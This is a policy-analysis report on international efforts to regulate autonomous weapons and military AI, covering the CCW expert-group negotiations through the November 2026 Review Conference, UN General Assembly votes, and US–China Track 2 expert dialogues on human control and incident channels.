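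Support for negotiations grew as the draft text developed. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) listed this statement among the session's highlights. A year later, more than 70 states supported this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

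The parties as a whole spent much less time on the subject. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, their annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. It followed a shortened format without a general debate, and the parties set the dates for 2026.

The experts' progress was also less secure than it looked. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of December 18, recorded provisional agreement on several passages but included the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Any delegation could therefore reopen a settled paragraph in the last week. Negotiators often use this rule because it lets them make concessions without being held to them if the deal collapses. It also rewards a government that waits until the others are desperate to finish. At an online meeting in January 2026, campaigners and other observers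 heard in den Bosch explain the latest changes. They were cautiously optimistic but still had concerns, according to Acheson's *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026).

### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

Most governments that want new rules favor an approach often called "two-tier". States would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully or keep under adequate human control, and regulate the rest.

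A drone that circles over a battlefield and attacks enemy radars would belong in the regulated group, because it homes in on a recognizable military signal and its operators know roughly where it will fly and for how long. A commander might have to limit the area, the duration and the types of target, and keep some way of calling the drone off. States would prohibit a similar drone sent into a city to look for fighters if the army's own engineers could not predict which people the software would pick out, since no limit on flying time would solve that problem.

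Supporters disagree about how much to prohibit. A narrow ban would cover only weapons that an army could never use within the laws of war. Using such weapons is already illegal, but one argument for the ban is that it would make governments consider whether a weapon could be used lawfully before they build it, and would give them a common standard for deciding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued since 2021 for a wider ban that would also cover any autonomous weapon designed to attack people. This wider ban would create new law, and it would take away weapons that some armies consider both lawful and useful, such as an automatic gun guarding a border.

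Russia sees no need for either version. Its delegate told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that existing law was enough and that autonomous weapons could make war less harmful to civilians, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to choose how.

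### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The group adopted its report on September 4, 2026, the last day of its last session. In den Bosch called it "a monumental result". The agreed elements include:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon;
- a statement that the laws of war apply, with related prohibitions;
- a requirement of human judgment and control, and an account of how people exercise them;
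- steps to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, based on the requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

The French delegate said the report confirmed the two-part approach but listed several omissions, including legal reviews of modified weapons, limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission settings, and technical standards for testing. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

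After a decade without an agreed description of autonomous weapons, the experts settled on "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by an operator. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, argues that this description resolves less than it appears to.

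The problem is the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be "functionally integrated", meaning that a sensor or computer counted as part of the weapon only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not count, because the battery can fire without it. In den Bosch told delegates that the new wording meant the same thing but avoided a term they interpreted in different ways. EJIL: Talk! doubts that the two phrases are equivalent. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire, in a different combination each time. Under the new wording, equipment might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could join such a chain, and governments might then have to legally review things that aren't weapons.

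This could also matter to rivals who want to warn each other about accidents. Even if China and the United States both used the agreed description, they could disagree about whether a network that had misidentified a ship was an autonomous weapon, and so about whether the agreed rules applied to the accident.

The agreement on human control is similarly loose. The Italian delegate said people could exercise control "directly or indirectly", so an engineer who set the target list months earlier might have it, as well as an officer who approves each shot. Russia could accept the principle while insisting that each government choose its own method, and the United States praised the same passages as a major advance.

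The American delegate also proposed that states voluntarily compare how they apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and said this would itself serve as "a confidence building and transparency measure". India, which wanted further deliberation rather than a rush to new rules, similarly asked for a forum to exchange experience of putting the agreed elements into practice. Neither proposal depends on whether the final instrument is binding, so both could begin while negotiations continue.

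### The November 2026 Review Conference

The experts left the next step to the parties, who were due to meet in Geneva from November 16 to 20. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

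Russia blocked the agenda on the first day of the conference, as it had in March 2022, which makes the shock of the invasion alone a less convincing explanation for the earlier obstruction. Delegates then met in private, and the main source for what followed is Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold wants a treaty and relied partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the account is detailed and the result is not in dispute.

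Early in the week, a clear majority backed the plan for a protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, all the plan's operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text in a diplomatic draft. Some delegations wanted the wording "consider and formulate" instead of "negotiate". Others wanted the new text mainly to clarify existing law and to add rules only "where necessary". This repeated the dispute over the narrow and wide bans, because a protocol that only restates the law cannot prohibit anything that is lawful now.

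On Friday afternoon someone proposed a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the convention is already a framework. Then the treaty's supporters began to make concessions. The protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and the presumption was soon dropped. At about two on Saturday morning, the text on the screen proposed negotiating an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions, but left open whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both had been removed.

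The parties instructed the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The verb "elaborate" had been used before. The parties will decide whether the instrument is a binding protocol or a voluntary framework only after the experts have drafted it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

| Date of mandate | What the parties asked the experts to produce | Verb |
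|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | "Possible measures" | Elaborate |
| November 2023 | "A set of elements of an instrument" | Formulate |
| November 2026 | "An instrument" | Elaborate |

The middle column shows some progress, since the experts now have to produce a whole text, while five years earlier they only had to discuss measures. But the 2026 mandate has the same weakness as the others, because every stage still needs consensus.

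The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" and said the rules had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, called it "an empty agreement". Thöni's description is fair relative to the previous mandate, but the new one falls short of the seven-state proposal from October, as the critics' objections suggest.

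Russia and the United States were not equally to blame for the result. The United States favored voluntary norms and helped to weaken the text during the week, but in Løvold's account of the last hours, only Russia refused the final wording. No public evidence shows whether Washington would have accepted the two o'clock version or whether American diplomats were content to let Russia take the blame.

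### Votes in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can request reports, call meetings and put governments on record, but it cannot bind states to a treaty they do not want. Austria has led a series of resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023. The first asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The second led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, open to all UN members, not just the convention's parties. The 2025 resolution also referred to the human role in the use of force and the risk of escalation. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign for a treaty, reported that the resolution had 30 co-sponsors besides Austria. The 2026 resolution called on the convention's parties to "advance to negotiations on an instrument".

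The Netherlands and South Korea, which founded the REAIM summits, started a second series of UN talks in 2024 on military AI in general, including software that advises commanders. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, describes 2025 as the year these talks broadened. The Secretary-General published a first report on military AI, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on it in 2026.

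The figures for autonomous weapons below come from the Assembly's disarmament committee, which votes first, and those for military AI from the full Assembly.

| Year | Autonomous weapons: for, against, abstaining | Military AI: for, against | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | No resolution yet | For | Against |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 159, 2 | For both | Against both |
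| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 167, 5 | Against both | Against both |
| 2026 | 163, 5, 9 | Unclear | Against, on autonomous weapons | Against, on autonomous weapons |

Support has barely changed. Russia has opposed every resolution whose result is clear. India voted against the first resolution on autonomous weapons but was not among the opponents in later years. In October 2026, the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel cast the five votes against.

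The most important change is the American switch in 2025. On autonomous weapons, it may reflect more demanding resolutions, since a government could support a request for a report in 2023 and later oppose a push toward negotiations without changing its mind. This cannot explain the vote on military AI, because Klare describes the 2025 text as similar to the one Washington had supported a year earlier. The new administration explained its position by telling the committee that the United States would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The switch put the United States on the same side as Russia, so relations between the two governments do not explain it.

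The military AI resolution led to a meeting in Geneva from June 15 to 17, 2026, where states and outside groups discussed what the Assembly might do next. Klare (2026) reports that it was the first UN gathering devoted to the subject. The United States did not attend, but it took part in the expert group's session on autonomous weapons in Geneva in late August, and in September it proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice.

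### What each route can and cannot do

Defenders of consensus have long argued that it keeps reluctant governments in the talks, and the American record in 2026 is the best evidence for this. The United States stayed away from the Assembly's exchange and declined to endorse the REAIM text, but it still sent diplomats to the expert group and helped write its report. The most likely reason is that it could veto any outcome it rejected, so attending carried little risk. Russia kept attending through the war in Ukraine, probably for the same reason.

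Some governments that want stricter rules also defend the current forum. South Africa asked for a mandate to negotiate but cautioned against moving the subject elsewhere, since splitting it among several forums could deepen divisions. South Korea wanted all the major states in the process so that any rules would work in practice. India warned against parallel sets of rules. Japan's delegate pointed out that the 128 parties include the main military powers, which would probably be missing from a treaty among willing states.

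Austria objected in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Panama doubted that the group was worth its cost if it only repeated ten years of discussion, and proposed limiting any deliberative mandate to five days of meetings a year. Belgium warned before the conference that failure to agree on a treaty mandate would damage confidence in the convention. Løvold concluded afterward that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would have to act elsewhere.

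Supporters of a vote point out that a large majority already exists, but its size depends on which states are counted. The 163 votes of October 2026 were for negotiating "an instrument", which could be voluntary. According to JURIST, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, about half the UN's members, that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. Some of these states might hesitate to negotiate without the United States. The nuclear powers' allies had mostly abstained on the Assembly's resolution on nuclear command, which suggests that American disapproval can reduce a majority when an alliance is involved.

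Governments have left a consensus forum before. In the 1990s, those frustrated with the convention's weak rules on landmines negotiated a complete ban outside it. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, but most other countries gave up the weapon, and for many years the ban looked like proof that a treaty could change behavior without the great powers. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty, arguing that they could not renounce landmines while Russia kept them. An autonomous weapons treaty without Russia could lose members in the same way, and faster, because they would be giving up a technology whose military value is still growing.

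The Arms Trade Treaty is a more hopeful example. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it in March 2013, and within days its supporters took the finished text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. This was possible because years of talks under a consensus rule had produced a text that most exporters could accept. The experts in Geneva may produce such a text for autonomous weapons. If they complete a serious draft by 2028 and Russia alone blocks it, supporters could take it to the General Assembly. The elements agreed in September 2026 are probably too thin to serve as that draft. Austria, which called them a solid basis, and Panama both wanted negotiations to begin but said that important parts were missing.

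A binding ban may do less to lower the risk of war between rivals than either camp assumes. A vote could commit Austria and Mexico to careful testing, but they are unlikely to face each other's autonomous weapons in combat. The exchange of national practice that the United States and India suggested would involve the armies most likely to fight each other. It would have to take place in the consensus forum, because Washington has refused to join such discussions in the other forum. Russia could presumably block the exchange in the consensus forum by blocking the agenda.

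The next US presidential election also complicates the talks. The new mandate runs to the end of 2028, and if the parties meet in November as usual, they will have to settle the instrument's legal form within weeks of the vote. In 2024, an approaching US election made Chinese officials unsure whether talks with Washington on AI were worth continuing. Governments that want a treaty may see the 2028 election as a reason to wait for an administration more open to one, while the current administration could refuse any binding text until it leaves office.

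## Unofficial dialogues between American and Chinese experts

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for more than four years when their governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began their dialogue in October 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. These are Track 2 talks, so the participants can't commit either government, but some of them link their work to the sentence on human control of nuclear weapons that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed in Lima in 2024.

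### How a Track 2 dialogue works

Two institutions usually run a Track 2 dialogue, and each picks its own team. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) organizes its side. The South China Morning Post reported that Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general who was then president of Brookings, led the teams at first. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official until July 2023, later took over the American side.

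About 30 people attend a typical round. Tsinghua CISS's interim report *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) describes a Chinese team of mostly professors and think-tank researchers, plus two retired senior colonels and "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Companies also take part. Michael Sellitto of the American AI developer Anthropic chaired a session in Milan in 2023, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 8th Round of “US-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence”* (2023).

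Private foundations pay for the meetings. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in spring 2024, names as funders the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded.

Many Track 2 organizers use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not say who said it. Brookings and Tsinghua were more cautious at the start. Chris Meserole, who helped set up their dialogue, recalled at a public webinar in January 2025 that the two sides agreed to keep it out of public view and published very little for the first few years (transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations*, 2025). Privacy matters most to the participants with the most to lose, such as a Chinese scholar who wonders aloud whether the People's Liberation Army (PLA) tests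 its drones properly.

Findings reach officials mostly through personal contact. One American participant in another dialogue told DefenseScoop that former officials "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. Some briefings are more formal, and some organizers put their advice in writing. For example, American and Chinese participants in talks on the digital economy agreed on recommendations to both governments, which the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published. Brookings and Tsinghua have mostly published separate documents, or essays in which named members of both teams speak for themselves.

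### Memos, scenarios and a glossary

The idea for the dialogue came from a session on AI at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, remembers Brookings representatives approaching the Chinese side afterward. Meserole said the Americans hoped that norms agreed between the two leading powers would later spread to other countries, as he thought norms on nuclear weapons had.

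Before the first rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful memos were those on how AI systems fail. A memo that describes these failures competently gives the other side less reason to expect the writers' country to field unsafe systems, and so less reason to join a race to the bottom on testing. But the memos could only reassure the people who read them, and a scholar's understanding of faulty training data doesn't show that a missile brigade understands it too.

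Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios for the American side. She deliberately left unclear which country had caused the accident, so participants had no national record to defend. The early scenarios were simple hypotheticals, including some about AI and nuclear use. Later, when the teams could meet in person, she mixed Americans and Chinese on the same side and had them deal with an AI mistake during a conventional war. The American and Chinese teams took turns choosing the subject, and Schneider found their choices informative because each team tended to pick the dangers that worried it most.

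The experts also disagreed about matters that had little to do with military secrets. At the 2025 webinar, Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar, doubted that the current approach to AI would produce systems as capable as people. Xiao said other Chinese scientists strongly disagreed. Schneider replied that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than its true state, because a leader who thinks a system is good enough may hand it decisions it can't handle.

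The teams began work on a glossary because they used the same words for different things. China told the UN talks in 2018 that a lethal autonomous weapon is, among other things, one that nobody can stop once it has started. The Pentagon's definition includes weapons that an operator can still override. An American and a Chinese expert could therefore agree to ban "lethal autonomous weapons" without agreeing on whether the ban covered the weapons that either country was likely to build.

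According to Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and the two reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. That may overstate the agreement, because its *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023) had described 25 "overlapping entries", which suggests only that both lists contained them. It also said the experts planned to release a joint glossary.

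The American and Chinese teams published two parallel glossaries rather than a joint one. The American version, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, appeared on August 30, 2024, with links to the Chinese version. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. The American glossary's definitions are unofficial, and it says that government policy will supersede them.

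The entry on "meaningful human control" illustrates the problem. Under its definition, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon and know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and designers and trainers must have made effective control possible. The American experts took this definition from a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The Pentagon's directive doesn't use the term and instead calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". A Chinese officer who looked up "meaningful human control" would learn how some American scholars define it, but not what the American military has promised.

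Parallel definitions can still be useful. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who joined the terminology group in 2023, said the group discussed that phrase to understand why the two sides defined it differently, rather than to settle on one meaning. An agreed definition might have hidden the difference behind vague wording. But a glossary with parallel definitions is a poor basis for an agreement, because negotiators would still have to choose a definition.

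### How the meetings fared in bad years

Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Co-Hosts US-China Artificial Intelligence Dialogue on Security Round V* gives the dates of the first four rounds. The table lists the rounds with known dates, along with the planned date of the 12th round.

| Round | Date | Place | Relations at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | October 23, 2019 | Beijing | Trade war under Trump |
| 2 | February 14, 2020 | Munich | Early weeks of the pandemic |
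| 3 | October 31, 2020 | Online | Three days before the US election |
| 4 | April 20, 2021 | Online | Biden's first months |
| 6 | April 7, 2022 | Online | Six weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine |
| 8 | September 29, 2023 | Milan | Almost eight months after the balloon affair |
| 9 | February 18, 2024 | Munich | Military talks resuming |
| 12 | Due in February 2025 | Munich | New American tariffs |
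| 13 | November 15–16, 2025 | Dubai | Two weeks after the trade truce |

The experts moved their talks online during the pandemic with little delay. Meserole thought it helped that they had already met twice in person and got to know one another over dinner.

It is harder to judge how the dialogue fared after August 2022. Fu and Allen chaired the sixth round in April 2022, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts Round VI of US-China AI Dialogue on Security* (2022). The next round with a known date is the eighth, held in Milan nearly 18 months later. The seventh took place sometime in between, so the experts met at least once in a period that included Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and the balloon affair. But the first six rounds were about six months apart on average, while the gaps before and after the seventh averaged almost nine months. The 12th and 13th rounds, on either side of the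 worst of the 2025 tariff fight, were also about nine months apart if the 12th went ahead as planned.

Worse relations probably account for some of the delay. Xiao said the dialogue became more difficult as more sanctions came out. Allen's departure from Brookings in June 2022 and China's strict pandemic border controls, which lasted until January 2023, also contributed. The meetings continued while Beijing was canceling military talks, and after the American government changed in 2021 and again in 2025.

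Beijing also had little reason to stop the dialogue, since calling off a seminar would have punished a think tank rather than the Pentagon. CISS could hardly have kept meeting a former American defense official against the government's wishes, so Beijing was at least willing to let the talks continue. There is no public sign that either government used the experts to pass messages during the balloon affair, and their contacts remain untested in a crisis.

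### From a crisis model to a list of measures

In November 2025, members of both teams published linked essays in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. The first, by Sisson, describes a crisis in four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. For example, an undetected software error on a surveillance drone (initiation) could cause it to jam a civilian port's radar (action). Two ships then collide (effect), and the port's government sends warplanes to shoot the drone down (response). If those warplanes also rely on AI, the response can start a second crisis.

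Melanie Sisson, a Brookings scholar, wanted the two governments to agree on which failures to tackle first. They could rank failures by risk (probability times seriousness), but she conceded that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. They could count the scenarios in which each kind of system might cause a crisis, though they would miss any they hadn't imagined. They could also start with the systems closest to deployment. Sun Chenghao of CISS preferred a mixture, with most attention on systems that are nearly ready and regular checks on the rest.

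Kahl's reply offered specific measures. They included:

- a shared list of the types of AI failure and incident;
- advance notice of exercises with drone swarms or other autonomous systems;
- text and voice checks to protect crisis calls from AI-generated fakes;
- a person's approval for any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between the two militaries;
- a promise that neither side would use AI to disrupt the other's nuclear command systems.

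Faked calls are a new problem and fairly easy to address. If an American duty officer hears a Chinese general's voice say that a missile launch was an accident, the officer needs a way to check that the caller really is the general. The two militaries could agree on a procedure for this without revealing anything about their weapons.

Kahl also explained that verification would be hard because inspectors can't tell from the outside whether a drone uses AI, and the same software may run on military and civilian networks. A government that opened its systems enough to prove compliance might expose weaknesses or help the other side's spies.

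Sun agreed that such measures were needed but complained that in many systems that nominally keep a person in charge, the person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. Xiao put more weight on politics, arguing that the two countries first had to rebuild basic trust. If she is right, Kahl has the order backward, since confidence-building measures are supposed to work between governments that don't yet trust each other.

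In June 2026 the Chinese team published its own collection, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Sun wrote there that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic and that experts could discuss extending the human-control principle to other strategic weapons. According to Qi Haotian of Peking University, officials should use an incident channel to establish whether an anomaly was real, local, faked or spreading, and leave blame for later. A first message might include the time of the event, the sector affected, the sender's confidence about who was responsible, any signs of fakery and the steps taken to contain it.

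### The September 2026 proposals

Two participants, Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai, published further proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) is the fullest press account.

Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against AI deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for infrastructure such as energy, finance and healthcare.

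These rules would bar machines from attacking nuclear command systems on their own, but people could still order such an attack. Sisson's rule would let an American general order an AI program to break into a Chinese missile brigade's communications, which Kahl's pledge of the previous November would forbid. The weaker rule is easier for a military to accept because it preserves that option, and it addresses the danger of a program exceeding its instructions. But it would do nothing to reassure Chinese commanders that the United States would not attack their systems on purpose.

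The rule would also be hard to check. The victim of a cyberattack can see the damage and perhaps the code, but not whether someone in the other capital approved the attack. Lu had warned at the 2025 webinar that earlier rules for cyberspace ended in mutual accusations for much the same reason. Like the American law on nuclear decisions, the rule might still have some effect at home.

Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. The American team had published its definition two years earlier.

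The third proposal was a military hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI. Jiang worried that two automated systems could react to each other. One country's defensive program might respond to suspicious activity on its network, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened. Over the hotline, an official could say that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

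Carla Freeman, a China scholar at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that the right person would answer. Baptista and Chen quote her argument that Chinese officials don't want to communicate until the top leadership has decided on a response, "which may take days if not longer". Beijing's refusal to take the American call about the balloon fits her argument. Qi's narrower channel might avoid part of this problem, since a duty officer could perhaps have advance permission to send a few technical facts. But the facts in an AI incident would often be embarrassing, and an officer who confirmed a Chinese malfunction without asking first would take a great personal risk.

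Neither government publicly endorsed the proposals. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel, which resembles the third proposal, but they adopted no rule on cyberattacks or nuclear command systems. The resemblance is weak evidence that the proposals influenced them, because the idea was already common and officials usually settle most of a summit's agenda more than two weeks in advance.

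The experts know whom to brief in China, because the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI there. In Washington, responsibility is spread among the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies, according to Baptista and Chen, and the Treasury led the 2026 talks.

### The Thailand meeting and the China–Europe dialogue

A different group of American and Chinese experts met in Thailand in May 2024, around the time of the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* does not name the organizer. The participants included Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, and a former senior American official who spoke anonymously. The American team met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterward.

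The group had begun with definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, then moved on to testing. In one exercise, an algorithm's mistake caused an imaginary country's weapon to hit another country's plane and kill the pilot. Participants soon realized that nobody would believe the attacker's claim of an accident unless that country had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. According to the former official, the exercise persuaded the Chinese side that general principles were not enough.

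The experts therefore worked on standards for investigating accidents. Neither military would let the other's investigators examine its wreckage, so each would need some other reason to believe that the other had found the cause and would keep the faulty weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it. The American team hoped to move toward finishing the standards in Thailand.

During one discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested a safety level of 75 percent and asked whether the result would be "one dead American". A former official at the talks thought the participant might have been joking. The official also assumed that someone at every meeting was collecting intelligence, but didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get the Americans' arguments to Beijing faster.

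CISS also ran four meetings with European experts in 2024 and 2025, together with the Geneva-based Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) describes two scenarios. In one, military software advising a commander mistakes a civilian ship for something else, and the countries involved have no standard way to contact each other. The other concerns AI weapons in a land war and who should answer for unintended harm.

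The participants favored a phased approach to confidence-building measures. Governments would start with technical problems, such as biased algorithms and unreliable systems, and with explaining their different technical approaches. They would then gradually share more information until they could quickly warn each other of incidents and serious weaknesses. This order is sensible if relations stay calm, but a quarrel could end the process before governments reach the last phase, which would help most in a crisis.

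The group also recommended inviting officials from defense and foreign ministries as observers. That would bring the talks closer to Track 1.5 and let officials hear them firsthand. It might also make the experts more guarded and give governments a reason to cancel the talks.

### Did the experts shape the Lima statement?

At the January 2025 webinar, Kahl listed human control of nuclear launch decisions among the points on which the experts had agreed, and said they were proud that Biden and Xi had endorsed it. He didn't say that the experts' agreement had caused the endorsement. Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, went further, telling the same audience that the progress "came from the publication of a common glossary".

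The dates count against Forrest's argument. The glossary appeared on August 30, 2024. Eleven days later, at the Seoul summit on military AI, China declined to endorse a text that included human control over nuclear weapons. The publication also contained two separate glossaries instead of a common one, and neither government had adopted either.

Kahl's version fits the dates better. By the spring of 2024, about seven months before Lima, Brookings had reported a common understanding that humans must control the "final decision to use nuclear weapons". The Lima sentence is closer to this than to the Western powers' 2022 pledge, which also covered the actions that inform and execute a decision. The similarity suggests a link, but any negotiator looking for the least that Beijing would accept might have arrived at the same words.

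The experts can claim little credit for the American half of the agreement, because Washington had already made a broader promise in 2022. China's acceptance of the principle in November 2024, after refusing it in September, is harder to explain. The two teams had agreed on it before the Seoul summit, but that was evidently not enough to change Beijing's position there. Chinese participants may have kept arguing for it in private that autumn, but there is no public record of this.

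No official from either government appears to have said publicly that the dialogue produced the Lima sentence. Officials often prefer to take the credit themselves, so their silence is only weak evidence that it didn't. Participants have a reason to credit the dialogue, because they need donors to keep paying for the meetings and governments to keep tolerating them, and being linked to a presidential agreement helps with both. Qi claims that Track 2 talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

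Convincing proof that the dialogue helped persuade Xi to accept the principle would have to come from the Chinese side. It might be a foreign ministry paper that recommended the principle and cited the dialogue, or the recollection of an official who got the idea from Fu or Xiao and took it to Xi's advisers. An American draft that borrowed the experts' wording would be weaker evidence, because it would show where the White House got the wording but not why Xi agreed to it.

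The anonymous participant in Thailand made a similar claim about 2023, that without Track 2 talks AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the Biden–Xi summit in California. The participant reasoned that officials need to feel comfortable with a complicated subject before recommending it to their leaders. This is plausible, but Biden and Xi could easily have taken up the subject without the experts. ChatGPT had made AI a concern of governments everywhere that year, and China had attended Britain's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park two weeks earlier.

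The dialogue most likely made the principle familiar to people who advised the two governments and gave them some evidence that the other side would accept it. That would have made the agreement easier to reach once the two leaders wanted one, though no public evidence supports a stronger claim.

### Access, independence and money

Chinese participants are less independent of their government than most American academics are. CISS says it carries out research commissioned by several ministries, including the foreign ministry. One member of the team in its 2024 report worked at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank affiliated with the Ministry of State Security. When a Chinese scholar supports a proposal, Americans can't easily tell whether that is a personal view or an approved position. But these ties also make the talks more useful as a channel, since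 a scholar with no official contacts would have nobody to report to. The American team also has ties to government, through people like Kahl, but its members are free to criticize the government in public.

Few serving officers take part. The published Chinese team list names only retired officers, although Zhu Qichao of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology helped close the Milan round. The people who would command autonomous weapons or answer a hotline have therefore had little chance to question their counterparts. Schneider also pointed out that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military, and that the United States had published its policies on military AI while the Americans were still waiting for comparable documents from China.

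Participants can face risks when they travel. China detained Michael Kovrig, a former Canadian diplomat working for the International Crisis Group, from December 2018 until September 2021, and in 2023 it widened its counterespionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security. The United States has canceled the visas of some Chinese scholars it suspected of links to intelligence agencies. American engineers also have to be careful not to break export rules in technical conversations. These risks are not known to have stopped a round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but they help explain why the two teams have met in Munich, Milan and Dubai.

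A few donors fund the dialogues. One of them, Forrest, made his fortune selling iron ore, mostly to China, so he has a commercial interest in calm relations with Beijing as well as the humanitarian one he describes. Brookings says its publications represent only their authors' views. The more practical danger is that a donor loses interest and a dialogue that outlasted the balloon affair ends because nobody will pay for travel.

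## Why some measures lasted and others lapsed

The Brookings–Tsinghua experts kept meeting while American and Chinese officials held no talks on AI. The table compares their dialogue with the other cases, with the AI measures first. The last column gives the highest level at which each measure has survived since its main shock, counting meetings that resumed after a break. New START was an arms control treaty, so it appears only for comparison.

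| Measure | Members | Form | Main shock | Outcome | Highest level of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western nuclear pledge, 2022 | United States, Britain, France | Joint statement | New US administration, 2025 | Persisted | On paper |
| Lima statement, 2024 | United States, China | Matching sentences in two readouts | New US administration, 2025 | Persisted | On paper |
| Official AI talks, 2024 | United States, China | Track 1 talks | New US administration, 2025 | Lapsed, then revived in 2026 | In meetings |
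| AI incident channel, 2026 | United States, China | Planned line for warnings | None yet | Too early to say | On paper |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 states, without China, Russia or India | Political declaration with plenaries | New US administration, 2025 | Text persisted, meetings lapsed | On paper |
| REAIM summits, 2023 | Between 45 and about 60 endorsers | Summits with open endorsement | New US administration, 2025 | Persisted, with fewer endorsers | In meetings |
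| UN expert group on autonomous weapons, 2016 | 128 parties | Talks under a consensus rule | Ukraine war, 2022 | Persisted | In meetings |
| General Assembly resolutions, 2023 | All UN members | Majority votes | New US administration, 2025 | Persisted | In meetings |
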